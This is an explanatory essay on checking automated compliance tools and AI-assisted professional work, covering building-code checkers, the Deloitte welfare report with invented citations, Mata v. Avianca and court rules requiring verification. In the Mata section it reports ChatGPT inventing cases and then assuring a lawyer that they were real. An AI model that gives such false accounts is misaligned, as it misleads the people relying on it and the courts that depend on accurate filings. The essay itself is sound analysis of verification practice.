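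A program that checks building designs needs a digital building model, a file that lists every door, wall and staircase as a separate object with its dimensions and position. A drawing made of plain lines is hard to check because nothing in the file identifies which lines are doors. Someone first extracts a rule from the building code and translates it into software, the formalisation step that causes so much trouble with statutes. The program then confirms that the model contains the data the rule needs, tests each object and reports the results.

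A rule might require doors on escape routes to have a clear width of at least 850 millimetres, meaning the gap a person can walk through when the door is open. The building model may record only the width of the door panel, and a 900-millimetre panel might leave a gap of 840 millimetres once the frame and the open door take up some of the space. A program that checks the panel width would then pass a door that breaks the rule. The builder may also have installed a narrower door than the architect drew. Measuring the installed door would reveal either problem in seconds, but few people would measure a door that has already passed.

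### Rules that a program can't test

Some building rules set measurable requirements, such as door width, while others call for judgement, such as a requirement for "adequate" ventilation. In *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected earlier estimates of how much of a building code a computer could process, and used a trained classifier to make their own estimate for China.

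| Rules | Share suitable for automation |
|---|---|
| South Korean requests for building proposals | 14% |
| Fire safety rules for houses in England and Wales | 19.7% |
| International Building Code | 32.6% |
| More than 150 Chinese codes, on average | 34.4% |
| British rules for healthcare buildings | 47% |

The studies defined "suitable" differently, so the table doesn't prove that British hospital rules are clearer than Chinese codes. *Unpacking Ambiguity* reports the share that people must check by hand as 53%, apparently the remainder after the 47% figure, and attributes it mainly to ambiguity. Regulators intended some of that ambiguity.

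If a building code has 300 clauses and a program can test 34.4% of them, a clean result covers about 103. The compliance report should list the other 197 as unchecked, or a reader may assume the building passed all 300.

These estimates predate current language models, which can write code for complicated geometry and have probably raised the share, but can't make "adequate" measurable. A programmer could replace the word with a number, for example by requiring the openable window area to be at least 5% of the floor area. Like a fixed distance for "near a school", that number would sometimes give the wrong result, so the report should identify every place where a number replaces a judgement.

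### A 2026 test on ten building rules

In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) had four language models write programs to check buildings against ten real rules. Working for a Singapore government agency, they gave the models each rule's logic in plain language and a practice building in which experts had labelled the relevant parts. In the most successful setup, one copy of a model planned the program, another wrote it, and a third ran it on the practice building and reported the mistakes, for up to 30 rounds. The finished programs then checked different buildings with 270 labelled parts.

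The researchers divided the number of parts that the program and the experts labelled identically by the number that either of them had labelled. Suppose the experts label ten doors, and the program labels eight of them correctly, overlooks two and wrongly includes two windows. Its score is

8 / 12 ≈ 67%.

Counting only the program's own ten labels would give 80% and hide the two doors it overlooked.

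GPT-5.5 scored about 97.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash, which an office can run on its own servers, scored 95.4%. The weakest model, a compressed version of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, scored about half as high as GPT-5.5. The four models averaged 85% with the full setup and 47% with only the written rule and no practice building. Writing a checker with GPT-5.5 cost $4.59 per rule.

These are good results for the middle of the process. But experts had already chosen the rules and settled what they meant, so the test skipped the first step and the hardest part of the second. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) still describes converting human-readable rules as the main bottleneck. The test also compared programs with a digital file, and no one measured a real door. The researchers scored the best version each run produced, which may overstate the models'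 performance, because an office checking a new building has no answer key for picking the best version. GPT-5.5's error rate would mean about seven wrong labels among 270, but the score treats missed violations and false alarms as equally bad, even though the difference matters a great deal.

The design's range of possible results is worth copying. Besides "pass", "fail" and "not applicable", a program could return a result saying that the building file lacked necessary data or that a person had to decide. For example, a door with no recorded width gets a warning instead of a pass.

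### Privacy and financial rules

Tests on privacy policies show why accuracy is a poor measure of a compliance checker. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (July 2026) reports that AutoCompliance, an older program that classifies sentences in privacy policies, was 78% accurate, with 59% precision and 40% recall. These figures imply that about a quarter of the cases contained what the program had to detect, so a program that never detected anything would have been about 75% accurate. Every combination of language model and prompt in the study beat AutoCompliance.

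A privacy policy is also only a promise about how a company will handle data. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) examined whether shops' policies told customers how long the shop keeps their data, how it destroys the data, how to get a copy and how to complain. The study called a site fully compliant if its policy covered all four, while acknowledging that the law requires more. Because this test looked at what the policy said, a shop could pass it without ever deleting any data.

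In the same study, two analysts had agreed on every answer before they compared their work with a language model's. The comparison exposed mistakes in the analysts' answers, which they corrected before scoring the model. Like STARA's corrected recall, the model's score may still be slightly too high, because the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the analysts and the model both made.

Looking at an app's code gets closer to what a company does. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) compared 11 methods of finding breaches of the EU's data protection law in Android apps. For single lines of code, the best language model's first answer was right 61.6% of the time. An agent did better when the task was to judge a whole file.

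A model can also wrongly decide that a law doesn't apply. In *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), Mistral-7B-Instruct recognised at most 8% of the cases that the law permitted, but nearly 100% of those outside the law's scope. It seems to have answered "not applicable" far too often. Giving models retrieved legal text lowered their accuracy on EU data protection and AI Act cases. Mistral-7B is small and old, and a current model may not make this mistake. Still, a reviewer should check every "not applicable" in a report closely, because it removes a rule from all the later steps.

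Specialised training has helped more than model size in detecting breaches of financial rules. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on examples generated from Chinese financial regulations. It detected non-compliant chatbot conversations better than GPT-5.1 and a Qwen model about 50 times its size. General safety filters are designed to detect general harms, so they may miss a promise of guaranteed returns even where financial rules forbid it. But the training examples and the test came from the same body of regulations, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle new rules.

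*Compliance-to-Code* (2025), which turns Chinese financial rules into programs, found that models often fail to identify exactly which data a rule requires. A fund's average balance, for example, is easy to confuse with its end-of-day balance.

### Commercial checkers

Some commercial products translate a company's written policy into logic, translate a question or an answer into the same logic, and use a solver to test whether the two are consistent. Suppose a travel policy allows business class on "flights over six hours", and an employee has a four-hour flight followed by a three-hour one. The solver will prove that business class is allowed if the software records one seven-hour journey, and that it isn't allowed if the software records two flights. Both proofs are valid, but the employee sees only an answer, with no sign that it depends on how the software recorded the trip.

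There is little independent evidence on such products. Anand and colleagues note that Solibri, a widely known building checker, requires someone to encode each rule by hand in the vendor's own rule language, and that many vendors don't release the code behind their checks. They left Solibri out of their comparison because its reports don't give a verdict for each part of the building. Their review isn't neutral, since they were presenting a rival method, but they describe a real difficulty for buyers. Nobody appears to have published an independent recall figure for these products. Until someone does, buyers should ask for a trial on a file in which they have planted violations.

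### Five missed doors and 30 false alarms

Suppose a program checks 1,000 doors in a hospital, and 50 of them break the rule on clear width. The program has 90% recall and 60% precision. It finds 0.9 × 50 = 45 of the bad doors, and since these are 60% of its warnings, it gives 45 / 0.6 = 75 warnings.

| | Breaks the rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program gives a warning | 45 | 30 | 75 |
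| Report lists the door as compliant | 5 | 920 | 925 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The program is right about 965 doors, or 96.5%, which is only 1.5 percentage points more than the 95% it would get right by passing every door.

Somebody will look at all 75 warnings, because replacing a door is expensive and the hospital won't do it based on a program's warning alone. Ruling out the 30 false alarms takes five hours, at ten minutes each. Nobody has a similar reason to look at the 925 doors on the compliant list. The five noncompliant doors on that list are now less likely to be found than before the check, because an insurer or a fire officer who might have measured them can see that they passed.

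If a false alarm costs $50 and a missed violation costs $5,000, the total is

30 × $50 + 5 × $5,000 = $26,500.

Suppose a more cautious setting raises recall to 98% and cuts precision to 20%. The program then finds 49 bad doors and gives 245 warnings, of which 196 are false. The total falls to

196 × $50 + 1 × $5,000 = $14,800,

although there are more than six times as many false alarms. This works only if the inspector keeps checking properly. After enough sound doors, an inspector may start to dismiss warnings without getting up.

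Auditors have the same priority. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), a study with the accounting firm PwC Germany, concluded that a checker should avoid "false positive predictions at all costs". In that study, a positive is a finding of compliance, so the error to avoid is passing a violation. A buyer comparing products should check that all the vendors use "positive" to mean the same thing. The six models tested, which are now very old, did much worse on German accounting rules than on international ones, so a recall figure from one set of rules may not hold for another.

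### Finding the missed violations

A reviewer can start with test cases whose answers are known. In a copy of the building file, the reviewer might add a door with a clear width of 849 millimetres, one with exactly 850, one with no recorded width, and one whose panel is wide enough but whose clear width is too small. If the program passes the last door, it has probably passed others like it. Even if the program catches all 20 of 20 planted violations, the rule of thumb for clean samples rules out only miss rates above roughly 15%. Whoever writes the program shouldn't see these cases beforehand, or it may work on them and few others.

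The report should also contain a trace for every result, including the passes. A trace connects the finding to the clause and the clause to the evidence:

| Part of the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Door 214 complies |
| Clause | Fire code, section 7.2, as in force on 1 March 2026 |
| Requirement tested | Width of at least 850 mm |
| Evidence | 900 mm, from the field "panel width" in the architect's file |

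A fire engineer who reads section 7.2 will see that the program used the wrong width. That could expose all five missed doors, because a mistake in a program tends to affect every similar object. The software that made the comparison should produce the trace, because a trace written afterwards by a language model may be a plausible account of a test that never took place.

Test cases and traces can't show whether the architect's file matches the building. To check that, someone has to re-inspect a random sample of the doors that passed. If five of 925 doors are bad, measuring 30 gives a 15% chance of finding at least one, and measuring 100 gives a 44% chance. A 95% chance would require measuring more than 400. It therefore makes sense to measure every door on the main escape routes and sample the rest. If a bad door turns up, the inspector should find out why it passed before deciding how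 many more to measure.

None of this helps with a rule that is missing from the report. If a separate rule requires fire doors to close by themselves and nobody listed it, its violations aren't among the 50, so the 90% recall doesn't include them. A second person should list the applicable rules without seeing the first list.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to examine its Targeted Compliance Framework. This IT system automatically penalises people on welfare who don't meet obligations such as looking for work. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy. Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, was highly critical. According to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025), a statement by the welfare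 advocacy group ACOSS, Deloitte could give no assurance that the system operated lawfully.

The department had checked the draft. Emails that DEWR (2025) later released show that an official sent Deloitte 12 corrections on 1 July, all about broken links or page numbers. The invented references had no links, so a check for broken links would not have caught them.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the Deloitte report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. He concluded that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", according to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). The book did not exist, but the report cited it six times, with a different page range each time. Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the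 press.

The legal errors were more serious, because a compliance analysis compares a system with the law, and an error about the law can undermine that comparison in a way that a fake book may not. The report quoted a "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a decision in Deanna Amato's case against the government. The judge's name is Davies, the court's orders contain neither those paragraphs nor the quotation, and the cited reference number belongs to an unrelated migration case. A footnote also cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the social security statute, which the department noted do not exist.

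On 22 August Deloitte told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. It replaced all six citations of the nonexistent book with one real book chapter that Crawford had co-written. A lookup would confirm that the chapter exists, but a reviewer would have to read it to see whether it supports all six sentences that cite it. Five days later the department forwarded a journalist's questions about the invented quotation, which was in the main text.

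In a September letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors had arisen. After finishing the review, staff used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. These tasks probably looked clerical, but a final check is useful only if nobody runs the text through a model afterwards.

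DEWR had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing the system's code. In a letter of 8 September that DEWR (2025) also released, the department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte repaid it. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

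*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the corrected report, published on 3 October, removed the invented quotation and references and disclosed the use of AI. But in its covering letter, Deloitte mentions disclosing only the approved tool that had analysed the code, not the tools that had caused the errors.

Deloitte and the department both maintained that the recommendations stood. They may be right, because much of the evidence came from the code, internal documents and interviews. The scandal showed that the report misstated some of its sources, but it would take another look at the code to find out whether Deloitte had overlooked any unlawful feature of the system.

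The department's later check of the footnotes shows how hard it is to catch every error, even when looking for them. An official checked about 140 footnotes and flagged more than 40 entries, some for trivial faults such as a misspelt name. The footnotes gave the wrong number for the same Ombudsman's report five times, and the official flagged the error three times but marked it "accurate" twice. In February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

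## Court orders and professional rules on verifying AI-assisted work

Deloitte had to repay part of its fee because its client could enforce a contract. A lawyer who files invented authorities answers to a judge, and since 2023 judges have often had to decide which checks to require and how to respond when nobody did them.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because a treaty, the Montreal Convention, gives passengers only two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had stopped the clock. The judge, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, later reconstructed what Schwartz and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, did:

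1. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". His first prompt asked for an argument and returned no cases. He then typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and the answers contained invented ones.
2. On 1 March LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury, because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style and read none of the cases.
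3. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support the argument. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Neither withdrew the brief.
4. The court searched too, without success. On 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to supply nine of the decisions.
5. On 25 April LoDuca filed eight, six of which ChatGPT had made up. In one of them, *Varghese*, the passenger's name changes partway through and the text stops without a conclusion.
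6. On 4 May the court ordered LoDuca to explain why it shouldn't punish him. Three weeks later Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. The answer was that they were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he said this answer had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

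The question was a poor check whenever Schwartz asked it, because the answer came from the system that had invented the case. He had also made a good check but explained away the result. Before at least one of the filings, he looked up *Varghese*, found nothing, and told himself that the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as an author in the fake decisions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research, but found that the lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Castel added that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the decisions were fake after Avianca's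 reply.

Invented cases are hard to get rid of. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in a court brief, which they promptly corrected. A search for *Varghese* can now turn up Castel's real decision, which discusses the fake case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that Lexis is adding to such decisions to warn that they contain "unverifiable citations".

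### Disclosure, certificates and existing duties

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas responded before Castel had imposed the fine. By 1 June 2023, lawyers in his court had to certify either that no AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", according to eDiscovery Today's *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative AI Required by Texas Judge* (2023). A lawyer who checked a case only by asking ChatGPT whether it was real would not meet this requirement.

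Another version of the order, quoted in Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?*, also covers people without lawyers. Everyone files the certificate when they join the case, along with their notice of appearance. There is usually no brief to check at that point, so the filer is promising a future check rather than reporting a completed one.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, considered requiring a similar certificate for every brief. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported that more than a dozen lawyers called the proposal unnecessary or ambiguous, or feared that it would discourage useful AI. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. In its announcement, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers that the existing rules already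 require careful checking and that "I used AI" is no excuse. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360 Pulse's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

Since September 2024, Starr's own district has required a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, under the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024). The rule covers briefs but not complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. In October 2025 a judge there sanctioned a Dallas lawyer, Javier Perez, for not disclosing his use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025). The sanction was not for fake citations. The rule requires disclosure even when every authority in a brief is real, and a brief that cites invented cases can comply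 with it while violating Rule 11.

A US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) combines the two approaches. The filer names the AI tool and certifies under penalty of perjury that they have reviewed the document themselves. Unlike most such orders, it expressly mentions "good and applicable law", so it would cover the citation of a real case that a higher court has since overruled.

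The American Bar Association and the English High Court have both applied lawyers' existing duties to AI-assisted work. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) relies on its model rules on competence, candour and supervision. Under the opinion, the amount of checking can depend on the tool and the task, but lawyers are expected to review everything that goes to a court. In one of the two cases the High Court heard together in *Ayinde* (June 2025), a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else did the research. It referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, because guidance alone was not enough.

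| Rule | Who must act | What they must check | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr's certificate | The filer, who promises that a human being will check | AI-drafted text, including quotations, citations and legal analysis | The court strikes filings by lawyers who haven't filed a certificate |
| Northern Texas disclosure rule | Whoever files the brief | Nothing beyond the ordinary duties | Sanctions for not disclosing |
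| Northern Georgia standing order | The lawyer or unrepresented party, independently | The document's accuracy, and whether the law is still good | Rule 11 sanctions, and possibly perjury |
| Fifth Circuit proposal | "A human", not necessarily the signer | All AI-generated text | Never in force |
| Opinion 512 | The lawyer, with managers responsible for policies and training | Everything that goes to a court | Advisory, but states can discipline lawyers under their own rules |
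| *Ayinde* | The lawyer who uses the research | Its accuracy, against authoritative sources | Anything from a public rebuke to contempt of court or a referral to the police |

General advice is much more common than firm requirements. In late 2025, a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray listed 479 entries for advice to be cautious with AI, 190 for disclosure or verification requirements, and 5 for bans on its use.

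### California's bill

California's Senate Bill 574 would write the duty to check into statute. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* analyses the text as it stood on 27 August 2026. A court paper could not contain any citation that a responsible attorney hadn't "personally verified", whether or not AI had supplied it. A lawyer who used AI would also have to take reasonable steps to verify its output and disclose the use to the court for every document. Breaching the citation rule would lead to the existing sanctions for improper filings, with the usual 21 days to withdraw the paper first. The bill still needed final votes in both houses by 31 August and then the governor's signature.

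In January the Senate had passed a version requiring the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation. An Assembly committee deleted "read". A lawyer could now argue that looking up a case is enough, although a lookup doesn't show whether the case supports the sentence that cites it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel objects that signing attorneys could no longer leave the checking to junior staff, which could make legal services more expensive. The added expense is a real drawback, but LoDuca's brief shows what can happen when the person who signs relies entirely on a colleague.

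The bill also appears to contain a cross-reference error that a mechanical check would miss. California law protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unwarranted legal arguments, which it identifies by a reference to "paragraph (2)". The bill makes the new citation rule paragraph (2) but doesn't update the reference. Read literally, the bill would move the protection to unverified citations and let a court fine clients for their lawyers' unwarranted arguments.

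The State Bar of California has proposed amending its professional rules to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Only the state's Supreme Court can adopt the change, which Demir still described as a proposal in autumn 2026. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of court holdings are not fabricated.

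### Who gets caught, and what happens to them

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main public record of these cases, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and mostly leaves out unproven allegations. It listed 129 cases in the spring of 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, about 68% of the cases (1,492 of 2,184) were American, according to a count by the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the US because court records are easier to get there.

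Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison (2025) quotes, isn't surprised that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools. Bar associations can't discipline people who represent themselves, many of whom have probably never seen a judge's standing orders.

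Judges have made the same mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two cases that don't seem to exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, which the judge then signed. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders in 2025 and later told a senator that their staff had used AI.

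Penalties vary widely. In August 2026 an Arizona appeals court struck out a quotation that appeared in neither of the two cases cited for it, but took no further action. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A Florida court that found at least 46 hallucinations fined the lawyer and referred him to the state bar (Law360 Pulse, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). The European Court of Human Rights imposed one of the harshest penalties, banning a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

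### Do the rules work?

The total in Charlotin's database can only go up, so its growth doesn't show that sanctions have failed. More people now use AI, and more opponents and judges look for fake cases. New cases per quarter have fallen in 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter, but part of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. The database grew by 736 cases after 9 June, when it held 1,598, according to Goodman in the *Law Society Gazette*. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, only about 590 of those cases were decided after 9 June, and roughly 140 were older decisions added late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as more decisions are found.

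Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, not to court rules, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The remaining errors may be harder to spot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Individual cases show that rules and warnings don't stop everyone:

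- The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited more in the very next sentence (Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*).
- A Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases, and the court fined him $2,500, as Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts.
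- At the British firm Pinsent Masons, a junior lawyer used an AI tool that gave repeated reminders to check citations. When the judge queried one, the lawyer sent a further AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case hadn't known about the AI, Goodman reports.

These examples can't show how many errors the rules prevented, because the database doesn't include lawyers who checked their briefs properly. The closest thing to a test is a remark by the Eastern District of Texas, whose rules already warned lawyers about AI errors. The court tightened those rules after seeing "an increasing number" of unverified filings, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. AI use was growing at the time, so the court might have seen even more unverified filings without the warning.

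Nobody appears to have compared courts that have such orders with courts that don't. Counting sanctions would be a bad way to do it, because a court that demands certificates probably also looks harder for errors. Suppose two courts each receive 1,000 AI-assisted briefs:

| | With certificates | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs with a false citation | 20 | 40 |
| Share that the court notices | 80% | 30% |
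| Cases in the database | 16 | 12 |

The certificates have halved the errors, but the court that requires them looks worse. A researcher could avoid this misleading comparison by drawing briefs at random from both kinds of court, before and after the orders began, and looking up every citation. The result would then not depend on which errors the judges noticed. The study should separate lawyers from people representing themselves, who may respond differently to a rule.

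### What carries over to lawmaking

Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases in two weeks because their client stood to lose money. A bill may have no reader with money at stake. Alex Smith of the software company iManage similarly says in Goodman's article that an opponent tends to catch AI errors in court, but errors in a contract stay hidden until something goes wrong and someone scrutinizes the contract.

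| | Court filing | Bill | US regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a reason to look for errors? | The other side's lawyers | Perhaps a lobbyist or political opponent | Perhaps a company that comments on the proposal |
| Who can demand to see the source? | The judge | A committee, if it thinks to ask | White House reviewers, and later a court |
| Who signs? | A lawyer, who vouches for the legal arguments | A sponsor, who usually vouches for nothing | An official, whose agency must give its reasons |
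| How does someone correct an error? | By withdrawing the brief | After it passes, usually with another statute | With another rule |

Courts also can't punish a legislator as they punished LoDuca. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from court proceedings over their legislative acts. Judges have similar protection. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit alleging that a state judge had let AI decide a case, without needing to determine whether the allegation was true. If a legislature wants to hold someone accountable for unchecked text, it has to write and enforce the rule itself.

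A certificate for AI-assisted bills could work like the statement British ministers already sign on whether a bill is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. A minister who can't say that a bill is compatible can state this and ask Parliament to proceed anyway. A legislature that adopted a certificate for AI-assisted bills would have to choose who signs it.

| Signer | Advantage | Problem |
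|---|---|---|
| The sponsor or minister | Can withdraw the bill, and answers to voters | May sign without reading the sources, as LoDuca did |
| The staff member who used the model | Knows what the model supplied | May have no legal training, and could take the blame for a superior's haste |
| A lawyer in the drafting office | Can check authorities and amendments | May not know where the policy or the factual claims came from |
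| An agency's chief lawyer, for regulations | Can hold back a rule | May be under pressure to issue it quickly |

No one on this list can vouch for everything. The staff member could certify which parts came from the model, and the drafting lawyer could certify the legal checks. The sponsor would sign last, to confirm that both statements exist and that the policy choices are the sponsor's own. All of them need the text early enough to read it. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI, but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

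The wording matters as much as the signature. "I have reviewed this bill for accuracy" is nearly impossible to prove false. For the Rented Scooter Bill, the drafting lawyer could sign something more specific:

> On 3 March I looked up every authority cited in the bill and the explanatory note. *Marsh v. Fleet Hire* does not exist, so I deleted the sentence that relied on it. I applied clause 1 to section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act as in force that day and read the result. I did not check the prediction of 30% fewer injuries.

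This statement describes checks that somebody has already made, whereas a lawyer who signs Judge Starr's certificate promises to make them later. The committee can also see from it which claim someone still needs to read and check. Anyone can repeat the lookup, so a false statement would be easy to expose.

A committee could refuse to consider an AI-assisted bill until it has the certificate, much as Judge Starr strikes filings by lawyers who haven't filed theirs. Penalising individual errors would be a mistake, because even careful checkers miss some, and a drafter who expects punishment has a reason not to report an error found late. It would be better to penalise false statements about what somebody checked, and to let signers correct a certificate without penalty until the final vote.
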